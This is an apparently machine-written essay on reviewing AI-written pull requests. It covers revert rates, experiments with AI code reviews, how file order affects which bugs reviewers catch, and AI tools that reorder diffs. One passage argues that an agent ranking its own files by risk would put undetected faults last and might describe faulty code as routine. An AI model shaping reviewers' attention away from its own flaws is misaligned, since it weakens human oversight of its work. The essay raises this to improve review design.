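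### No rise in reverts

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers when they started using AI. Reverts should have become more common if thinner reviews had let many more serious faults through. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request.

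In open-source projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues similarly found that agent-authored pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than human ones, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison does not adjust for the kind of task, and developers mainly gave agents repetitive, well-defined work. The researchers traced each bug to the commit that had last edited the lines its fix changed. This is more precise than the latent-bug label in the 2026 mining study, which was based on the last pull request to change the file.

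Together, the two studies are good evidence against the claim that tired reviewers let AI-written code through and quality collapses. They are weaker evidence that quality held steady. A revert removes an entire pull request, so it makes sense only if someone notices the problem soon, knows which pull request caused it and can do without the rest of the change. In the online shop, a developer who discovered the thousand per cent discount would probably correct one line in Quote.java and leave the members' discount in place. That bug fix wouldn't change the revert rate.

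Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues estimate 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Revert counts also exclude defects that nobody has found yet and code that works but is hard to change later.

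AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means that developers seldom used AI to write pull requests that undid earlier changes. The figure doesn't measure how often developers undid AI-written changes.

Flat revert rates don't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary, because AI review began at the same time. The AI reviewers may have caught defects that people would otherwise have caught, or the changes may have contained fewer serious defects to begin with. The company's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

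### Experiments with AI reviews and AI labels

Measuring what reviewers miss requires planted defects. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 issues in twelve programs of 75 to 528 lines and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. People had written the code, so the experiment tests AI help for reviewers rather than the review of AI-written code. The developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

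| Outcome | Unaided | With ChatGPT's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average, but developers who were given these reviews found 50 per cent in total, the same as the unaided group. The total would have been about 71 per cent if they had kept ChatGPT's issues and then searched as thoroughly as the unaided group, assuming that ChatGPT and people find issues independently. The shortfall may be because ChatGPT found the same easy issues that people find anyway. But developers with an AI review also concentrated on the lines it mentioned, which suggests that they searched less elsewhere.

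The two identical medians make the result look more precise than it is. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2. If half of unaided reviewers find an issue, this interval is compatible with 33 to 66 per cent of reviewers finding it with ChatGPT's help.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much, because the AI reviews did not help reviewers detect more "high-severity issues". These were the planted issues, which two developers rated 2.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 3. About seven in ten concerned maintainability, so "high-severity" overstates the danger most of them posed.

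Current models find far more issues than GPT-4 did, so the condition with a complete review is more relevant today. Developers in that condition kept almost everything in the review but saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. The complete reviews included every planted issue, so this condition can't show whether people overlook the one defect that a very good AI reviewer misses.

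*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how believing that an AI wrote the code affects the way people review it. Thirty-two practitioners each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but some parts were labelled as chatbot-generated. Each part had the label for some participants and not for others.

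Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60 per cent) on one 25-line piece. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues use as a sign of how closely someone is reading, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The label may also lose its effect where it is common, such as at a company where 90 per cent of pull requests carry it.

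Neither experiment varied the size of a change or the position of a file within it. In Tufano and colleagues' model, reviewers had the lowest odds of finding issues in the two longest programs, but those programs also contained different issues from the others. Khojah and colleagues rotated the order of their four files and found no clear effect on how long people looked at them. Each file was a separate review of up to ten minutes, so time spent on the first file did not reduce the time available for the last.

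Field studies mostly report how developers respond to AI reviews. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where 238 practitioners had access to an AI review tool. They marked 73.8 per cent of its comments as resolved, but pull requests took longer to close. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, where developers generally preferred an AI review at the start to an assistant they could question on demand. Tufano and colleagues instead suggest showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. Starting with an AI review, as the WirelessCar developers preferred, may well narrow reviewers' search for defects.

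### What carries over from human-written changes

Reviewers probably have the same limits on memory and attention when an agent, rather than a person, wrote the code. They see the change in the same kind of diff and file list, and they have the same limited time to read it. When they reach Quote.java, they still have to remember what Discount.java returned, and their attention probably still declines further down the list.

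The size of these effects depends on the defects. Fregnan and colleagues' 17-point drop between the first file and the last comes from a wrong comparison and a missing "break", mistakes that agents may rarely make. If agents' mistakes are more often delocalised, large changes will be harder to review than the older experiments suggest, but if most are visible in a single line, working memory will matter less. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic review of the subject, says the field had lacked a consolidated account of the types of bugs and their causes.

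One study suggests that reviewing agents' changes doesn't require much more knowledge of the surrounding code than reviewing human changes. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agent-authored pull requests and found that 6.5 per cent named something in the project outside the change, such as an existing function to use instead. The share rose with project size, but it also did for human pull requests, and there was no robust difference between the two. The method misses many such references, and it can't detect a connection that the reviewer overlooked.

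How often defects occur matters too. Baum and colleagues planted nine or ten in each large change, so finding defects regularly gave participants a reason to keep reading. An AI agent's 2,000-line change might contain only one. A reviewer who finds a third of ten defects may not have a one-in-three chance of finding a single defect after hours of reading code with nothing wrong in it.

The reviewer may also be the first person to read the code. The number of defects that reach users depends on how many are caught before review as well as on the reviewer's effectiveness. Suppose a human author catches half of the defects while writing and rereading, and the reviewer catches 35 per cent of the rest. About 33 of every 100 defects get through. If an agent's code starts with the same number of defects and nobody reads it before review, the same reviewer lets 65 through. Agents test and correct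 their own work, so the real difference could be much smaller or even reversed.

Descriptions are harder to interpret when an agent writes them. SmartBear believed that developers may catch their own mistakes while explaining their code, but a developer who lets an agent write the explanation may skip that check. The description may still make the reviewer complacent. If the agent derives the description from its own code, it may also present a mistake in the code as intended. The original request is a better standard for checking the code. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their reviews, some to check whether the code did what was requested.

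Reviewers seem to notice some mismatches between a pull request's description and its code. Duma and colleagues cite a study by Gong and colleagues in which agent-authored pull requests with inaccurate descriptions took longer to merge and were less likely to succeed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who generally did not object to AI authorship itself. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests and a person who would take responsibility for the code. These are stated preferences, and reviewers may act differently when many pull requests are waiting.

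That responsible person matters because reviewers often need to ask why the code was written that way. An agent-authored pull request may come from a colleague who can answer questions about it, from one who never read it, or from an account that nobody monitors. Reviewers can ask the agent instead, and in the projects with both kinds of pull request, 26 per cent of people's comments on agent-authored ones were instructions to an AI. An agent can explain what the code does and change it on request. But if the task description left something out, such as whether a discount of 10 means ten per cent, only the person who wanted the discount knows the answer.

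## Whether the order of files can be made neutral

Alphabetical order looks impartial because nobody arranges the files for the review at hand. Rahman and colleagues argue that it still shouldn't count as a neutral default. Whether they are right depends on what "neutral" means, and at least three meanings are reasonable:

- Author independence: whoever wrote the change can't decide which files come first.
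- Equal scrutiny: every file has the same expected chance of a careful reading.
- No favoured reading: the order doesn't push the reviewer towards one account of what the change does.

Alphabetical order is not independent of the author, because authors name their files. Fregnan and colleagues renamed files in their experiment to change where the bugs appeared in the order. An author who wanted a new file read late could put it in a folder called "util". This is harder with an existing file, because the diff would show the move. Most authors presumably choose names without thinking about review, but their choices still determine the order.

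Alphabetical order doesn't give files equal scrutiny. Reviewers found the corner-case bug 61 per cent of the time when it was in the first file and 36 per cent when it was in the last. Alphabetical order also disadvantages the same code each time. In an online shop, for example, the shipping folder comes after the billing folder in every pull request that touches both, so reviewers read the shipping code later.

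Alphabetical order is more neutral in the third meaning, since file names seldom imply a theory about the change. But the first file can still affect how a reviewer interprets the change. A reviewer who opens Discount.java first will probably think the shop's change is about prices, and one who opens Quote.java first may think it is about shipping. An order that makes a change easier to understand does so partly by suggesting a way to read it, so this kind of neutrality conflicts with helping the reviewer.

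The table applies the three tests to alphabetical order and six alternatives.

| Order | Author independence | Equal scrutiny | No favoured reading | Cost to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | No | No | Mostly | Moderate: separates related files in different folders |
| Random | Yes, if the author can't influence the draw | Yes | Only on average | High |
| Shuffled groups of related files | Partly | Roughly | Partly | Low |
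| Opposite orders for two reviewers | Mostly | Nearly | Partly | Low |
| Riskiest files first | Depends on the measure of risk | No | No | Varies |
| Reviewer's own choice | Mostly | No | No | Low for a reviewer who knows the code |
| Rule fixed by the project | Mostly | No | No | Low if the rule suits the change |

### Random order and shuffled groups

Randomising the order of files spreads missed bugs evenly between the files without reducing the total. If a tool puts the file with the corner-case bug first or last with equal probability, a reviewer's chance of finding the bug is the average of 61 and 36 per cent, or about 48 per cent. The same is true of a similar bug in the other file. In a fixed order, reviewers would find 61 per cent of such bugs in the first file and 36 per cent in the last, which also averages about 48 per cent.

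A random order also scatters related files. In a random list of n files, the chance that two particular files are neighbours is 2/n, which is 40 per cent for the shop's five files and 10 per cent for a list of twenty. Alphabetical order always keeps Discount.java next to Invoice.java, because they share a folder. But it puts Discount.java and Quote.java, which contain the two halves of the bug, three places apart, while a random order puts them two places apart on average. Still, most of the developers Baum and colleagues surveyed rated an order with no recognisable rule among the worst.

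A random order would have to stay the same when a reviewer closes the page and comes back, and the platform would have to draw it after the author submits the change. If the order depended on the contents of the change, an author could keep making trivial edits until a particular file came last. With five files, this would take about five attempts on average.

Shuffling whole groups of related files is less disruptive than shuffling individual files. Baum's first principle is to keep related parts together, and Fregnan and colleagues note that the theory doesn't cover which files should come first in the list as a whole. A tool could therefore keep each group intact and randomise the order of the groups. Suppose twelve files form three groups of four. Without shuffling, their positions run from 1 to 12. With the groups shuffled, the first file in each group has an average position of 5 and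 the last has an average position of 8, so the largest gap in average position shrinks from eleven places to three.

Shuffling groups of related files works only if the change has several groups. All the edits in the shop's pull request depend on each other and form a single group, so shuffling would leave the order unchanged. Someone also has to decide which files belong together, and that grouping already suggests an interpretation of the change.

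### Opposite orders for two reviewers

If two people review the same change, one could read the list of files from the top and the other from the bottom. Each reviewer misses the corner-case bug 39 per cent of the time when its file comes first and 64 per cent when it comes last. If the two work independently, the chance that both miss the bug is the product of their separate chances, which is 15 per cent (0.39 × 0.39) when the file comes first for both, 41 per cent when it comes last for both, and 25 per cent when it comes first for one and last for the other.

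| Arrangement | Bug in the first file alphabetically | Bug in the last file alphabetically | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, alphabetical order | 61% | 36% | 48% |
| Two reviewers, both alphabetical | 85% | 59% | 72% |
| Two reviewers, each with a separate random order | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Two reviewers, opposite orders | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a second reviewer, which raises the average detection rate by 23 percentage points. Reversing that reviewer's list adds only three more. The gain from reversal is half the square of the gap between the two detection rates, here 0.25²/2. With the rates for both of the experiment's bugs combined (57 and 40 per cent), it would be about 1.4 points. The stronger argument for opposite orders is that they raise the chance of catching a bug in the worst position from 59 per cent, with the same order, to 75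 per cent.

Real reviewers aren't independent, because some bugs are hard for everyone. This lowers the detection rates for two reviewers but can make opposite orders more valuable. In the extreme case, two people with the same order would always catch or miss the same bugs, so the rates would stay at 61 and 36 per cent. With opposite orders, one of them would always see the bug in the better position, so the pair would catch it 61 per cent of the time wherever it was. Opposite orders would then raise the average by 12 points, compared with three if the reviewers were independent.

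If two reviewers read the files in opposite orders, they may still be less likely to catch bugs in the middle of the list. If detection falls steadily from 61 to 36 per cent over five files, the pair catches a bug in the middle file 73 per cent of the time, almost the same as at the ends. If detection drops to 36 per cent right after the first file, they catch it only 59 per cent of the time. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment can't show which pattern is right, and it didn't include pairs of reviewers.

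Reversing a list makes the code only slightly harder to understand, because neighbouring files stay next to each other. A reviewer may see code that uses something before the code that defines it, but Baum's principles put grouping ahead of sequence. A bigger practical problem is that the second reviewer may skim once the first has approved. Seeing the first reviewer's comments may do less harm. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a visible comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds, and reminded them of problems they wouldn't usually look for.

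### Risk, choice and fixed rules

Putting the riskiest files first gives up equal scrutiny to find more bugs. Suppose a change has one file with a 30 per cent chance of containing a bug like the corner case and another with a 10 per cent chance. If the riskier file comes first and the other last, a single reviewer catches about 22 bugs in every 100 such changes (0.30 × 61 + 0.10 × 36). Reversing the files lowers that to 17, and a random order gives 19. So if the tool's estimate of risk is right, treating the files equally by randomising their order means missing two or three more bugs per 100 changes.

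The estimate may be wrong, however, and developers can influence it. If the tool sorts by edited lines, a developer can push a file down the list by padding the others. Fregnan and colleagues also suggest identifying "arid" files, which contain little worth reviewing, and putting them last. This seems safer, since it is easier to recognise an automatically generated file than to predict where a bug is, but misclassifying a faulty file as arid would put it in the worst position.

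Letting reviewers choose the file order takes most of the control away from the author, though the author's description may still influence where they start. It doesn't equalise scrutiny, because reviewers have their own habits. Someone who always begins with familiar code, for example, will always reach unfamiliar code late. Bouraffa and colleagues recommend letting reviewers reorder the list freely and showing a summary and the edit size beside each file to help them choose.

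They also found that reviews in non-alphabetical order made up 44.6 per cent of all reviews but only 36 per cent of approvals, and suggested that these reviewers may have been more critical. This is weak evidence for letting reviewers choose the order, because reviewers who are about to approve probably comment less and so have fewer chances to depart from alphabetical order.

A project can instead fix a rule in advance. Git, the program that most projects use to record changes to their code, can read an order file, which is a list of file-name patterns. Git shows files that match the first pattern first, then those that match the second, and so on. The shop might use this one:

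```
src/members/*
src/billing/*
src/shipping/*
test/*
```

Level.java would then come before the discount code that depends on it. Authors would still name their files, but renaming a billing file couldn't move it ahead of the members folder. The project would have to use the order file from its main branch, since otherwise an author could edit that file in the same pull request.

Git applies the setting to the diffs it produces itself, so a review website needs its own version of the rule. GitLab's *Group code with specs when sorting diffs* proposes that the platform, which is similar to GitHub, ignore the words "spec" and "test" when comparing file paths, so that code and its tests appear together.

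A fixed rule is predictable, and anyone can check whether the tool followed it. But it puts the same files last every time, just as alphabetical order does. A project could reduce this problem by reversing the rule every other week, though the order would then be somewhat less predictable.

### What AI ordering tools do

In 2023, *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* proposed using large language models to identify the files that most need attention. Several companies now offer AI tools that group or reorder a change. Three come from companies whose AI also writes code, and are described in GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview* (2025), Cognition's *Devin Review* and Amp's *Intelligently Ordered Diffs*. Three others are CodeRabbit's *Change Stack*, Sourcegraph's *Diff Tour* and the grouped view in the review tool cubic.

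| Company | How the AI arranges the change | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Groups related changes, such as refactorings or test improvements | Opt in to the preview |
| Cognition | Puts related edits together, with explanations | Mark files as viewed |
| Amp | Puts the files that best explain the change first and shows tests and generated code in muted colours below | Switch back to alphabetical order |
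| CodeRabbit | Forms numbered layers, with foundations before the code that depends on them | Switch to a view by file, or ignore the tool |
| Sourcegraph | Puts important files first and groups related files into sections | Read the ordinary diff instead |
| cubic | Puts core logic first and usually puts tests and generated files later | Switch to a view by folder |

None of the six companies' documentation describes a test of whether people find more defects with the new arrangement. Xu (2026), in *How CodeRabbit Review reads a PR*, cites a benchmark in which CodeRabbit had the highest recall, meaning it caught the largest share of real issues. But the benchmark measured the issues that the AI found, not how well people review with the layers. Xu also acknowledges that a layered view can be worse than a flat list if the groups are wrong, because the reviewer then has to reconcile the explanation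 with the code.

These tools, like Baum's principles, are mostly meant to help reviewers understand the change, which makes them somewhat less neutral. Amp and cubic put tests low in the list, as alphabetical order usually does. Reviewers in Spadini and colleagues' experiment found far fewer of the bugs in the tests when they saw the production code first, so a team that relies heavily on its tests may not want a tool that describes tests as less relevant.

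CodeRabbit's layers also leave out files that match its ignore rules or the project's own filters. This usually makes sense for generated files, but a reviewer who uses only the layers cannot find bugs in the excluded files, whereas even the last file in a list gets some attention.

CodeRabbit warns that a later run may group the same pull request differently, so a reviewer who returns after the author has made corrections may find the change rearranged. Sourcegraph instead generates each tour once and shows the same one to everyone. This is more predictable, but every reviewer reaches the same files last, which loses the benefit of giving reviewers opposite orders.

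### Who should choose when an AI wrote the change

The system that wrote a change may be able to explain it well because it has information about the change's purpose. Xu presents CodeRabbit's order as the one the author would use to explain the change, often the order in which the author had to reason through it. This order helps if the author's reasoning was right, but a reviewer who follows mistaken reasoning may accept the mistake.

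Letting the same system rank files by risk also creates a more specific problem. A coding agent that detects a possible fault in a file will usually test it and try to fix it before submitting the change. The faults that remain are more likely to be in files where the agent detected no problem, and it would rank those files last. In the shop, an agent would have corrected the mismatch between Discount.java and Quote.java if it had detected it. Otherwise, it might describe Quote.java as a routine update and place it near the end. This is an argument rather than a finding, but an experiment could test it by checking where agents rank the files in which people later find defects.

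A second AI system that can't see the first one's conversation is less likely to repeat its assumptions. It is only partly independent, because different models may miss the same kinds of problems and both may rely on the description that the first one wrote. A different company's product may also use the same model, since many products use models from the same few developers.

GitHub's guide to AI-generated code advises developers to design a stack of small pull requests before generating any code, with foundational changes at the bottom and the code that depends on them above. Developers can plan the stack with Copilot, but GitHub tells them that they "own the shape of the stack". The order then comes from someone who knows what the feature is for, though that person is still on the author's side of the review.

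For AI-written changes, a fixed project rule for file order seems the best default, because the agent can't adapt it to the change and reviewers can learn how it works. If a change is hard to follow, the reviewer could switch to an AI's grouping, preferably from a system separate from the one that wrote the change. Amp offers this choice with a simple button that switches between the two orders, although Amp's own AI does the ordering.

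### Remedies that leave the order alone

The tools from Cognition, Sourcegraph and cubic all have progress marks like GitHub's "Viewed" label. Rahman and colleagues propose separate marks for files that a reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed or commented on. They also propose a warning when comments are concentrated in a few files, but they haven't tested these ideas.

Such marks can prevent a reviewer from forgetting a file, but they can't ensure that the reviewer reads it carefully. In cubic, marking a group as viewed marks every file in it, and Devin Review can mark all files at once. Recording the time each file is on screen would make accidental false records less likely. It would also show when reviewers spend less time on the last file, as they did in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment. But if teams set a minimum time, some reviewers would leave the page open without reading.

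Another option is to review a long change in several sessions. A reviewer with twenty files could read files 1 to 10 on the first day, then read backward from file 20 to file 11 on the second. No file would come later than tenth in a session, and the reviewer would have nothing extra to read. For changes of more than 50 files, cubic shows one group at a time, which provides natural stopping points.

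Splitting a review into sessions helps only if attention declines for a reason that a break can relieve, such as tiredness or accumulated information. The last file in the 2022 experiment was at a disadvantage even though the change had only about 250 lines, so limiting each session to an hour or two might not remove the effect. A break also makes it harder to remember files from the earlier session. If Discount.java is in the first session and Quote.java in the second, the reviewer may have forgotten what the method returned.

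Some tools instead reduce how much reviewers have to read. CodeRabbit's *The diff says 1,400 lines. The change is six* (2026) describes a view that shows moved code as moved rather than as a deletion and an addition, so that the edits stand out. Devin Review has a similar feature. Reviewers can often skim moved code safely anyway, so these features may do more to save time than to help find additional defects.

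With a checklist, reviewers know what to look for, wherever it appears in the file order. The 2022 experiment that reused Baum and colleagues' three jEdit changes mainly tested this idea. Its 67 developers reviewed the code unaided, with an 18-item checklist, or with a guided version that took them through the same items class by class and method by method. The researchers made sure that at least one item related to each defect without giving it away, which a team writing a general checklist can't do.

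The results were mixed:

- In the 233-line change, developers with the ordinary checklist found more defects (p < 0.1) and found them faster (p < 0.05) than those without one.
- In the small change, developers with the guided checklist found more defects (p < 0.05), but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for cognitive load, stress, working hours and review time.
- In the 490-line change, after the same adjustments, developers with the guided checklist found fewer defects (p < 0.1).

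There were at least twelve comparisons (two kinds of checklist, two measures of performance and three changes), so about one would reach p < 0.1 by chance. Participants also found few defects overall. The ordinary checklist did lower the reported cognitive load in the 233-line change (p < 0.01), which fits the idea that it saves reviewers from remembering what to check.

The guided version comes closest to enforcing equal scrutiny, because it takes the reviewer through every class and method. Its users took about half an hour longer on average to complete the experiment, and both versions got a D for usability. The researchers suspect that the strict sequence left too little freedom in the larger changes. They didn't measure detection by file position, so it is unknown whether either checklist helps reviewers find defects in files near the end.

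### Position effects in AI reviewers

The position of a fault in the input can also affect whether an AI reviewer finds it. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 794 files with known security flaws. They asked each model whether a file contained a particular type of flaw and, if so, on which line. The highest share of flaws found for each type ranged from 31 per cent for cross-site scripting, which lets attackers run their own code in another person's browser, to 60 per cent for path traversal, which gives them access to files outside the permitted folder.

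Models were less likely to find flaws that came later in a file. File length could explain this, because only long files have late positions. The 2026 mining study of pull requests has the same problem. Sovrano and colleagues therefore took five flaws of each type and moved the same faulty code through files of different sizes, 500 characters at a time. The models still tended to miss flaws near the end of larger files. Sovrano and colleagues call this "lost in the end", whereas in earlier research models mostly overlooked information in the middle of a long text.

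Dividing the files into smaller pieces raised the share of flaws found by more than 37 per cent on average. It may also produce more false alarms, since each extra piece gives the model another chance to report a flaw that isn't there. Current models are much stronger than the six tested, and the effect of position may be weaker or different in them. The experiment tested positions within a single file, but a tool that pastes all the files of a pull request into one input in alphabetical order could create the same problem for the last files.

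If so, a person and an AI that both start at the top would both review the same files least well. This is easier to correct for the AI, because a tool can run it again with the files reversed without tiring a reviewer. The tool can also give the model one file at a time, so that no file comes late in a long list. Reviewing files separately can't replace reviewing the whole change, because Quote.java alone doesn't show that Discount.java returns 10 to mean ten per cent.
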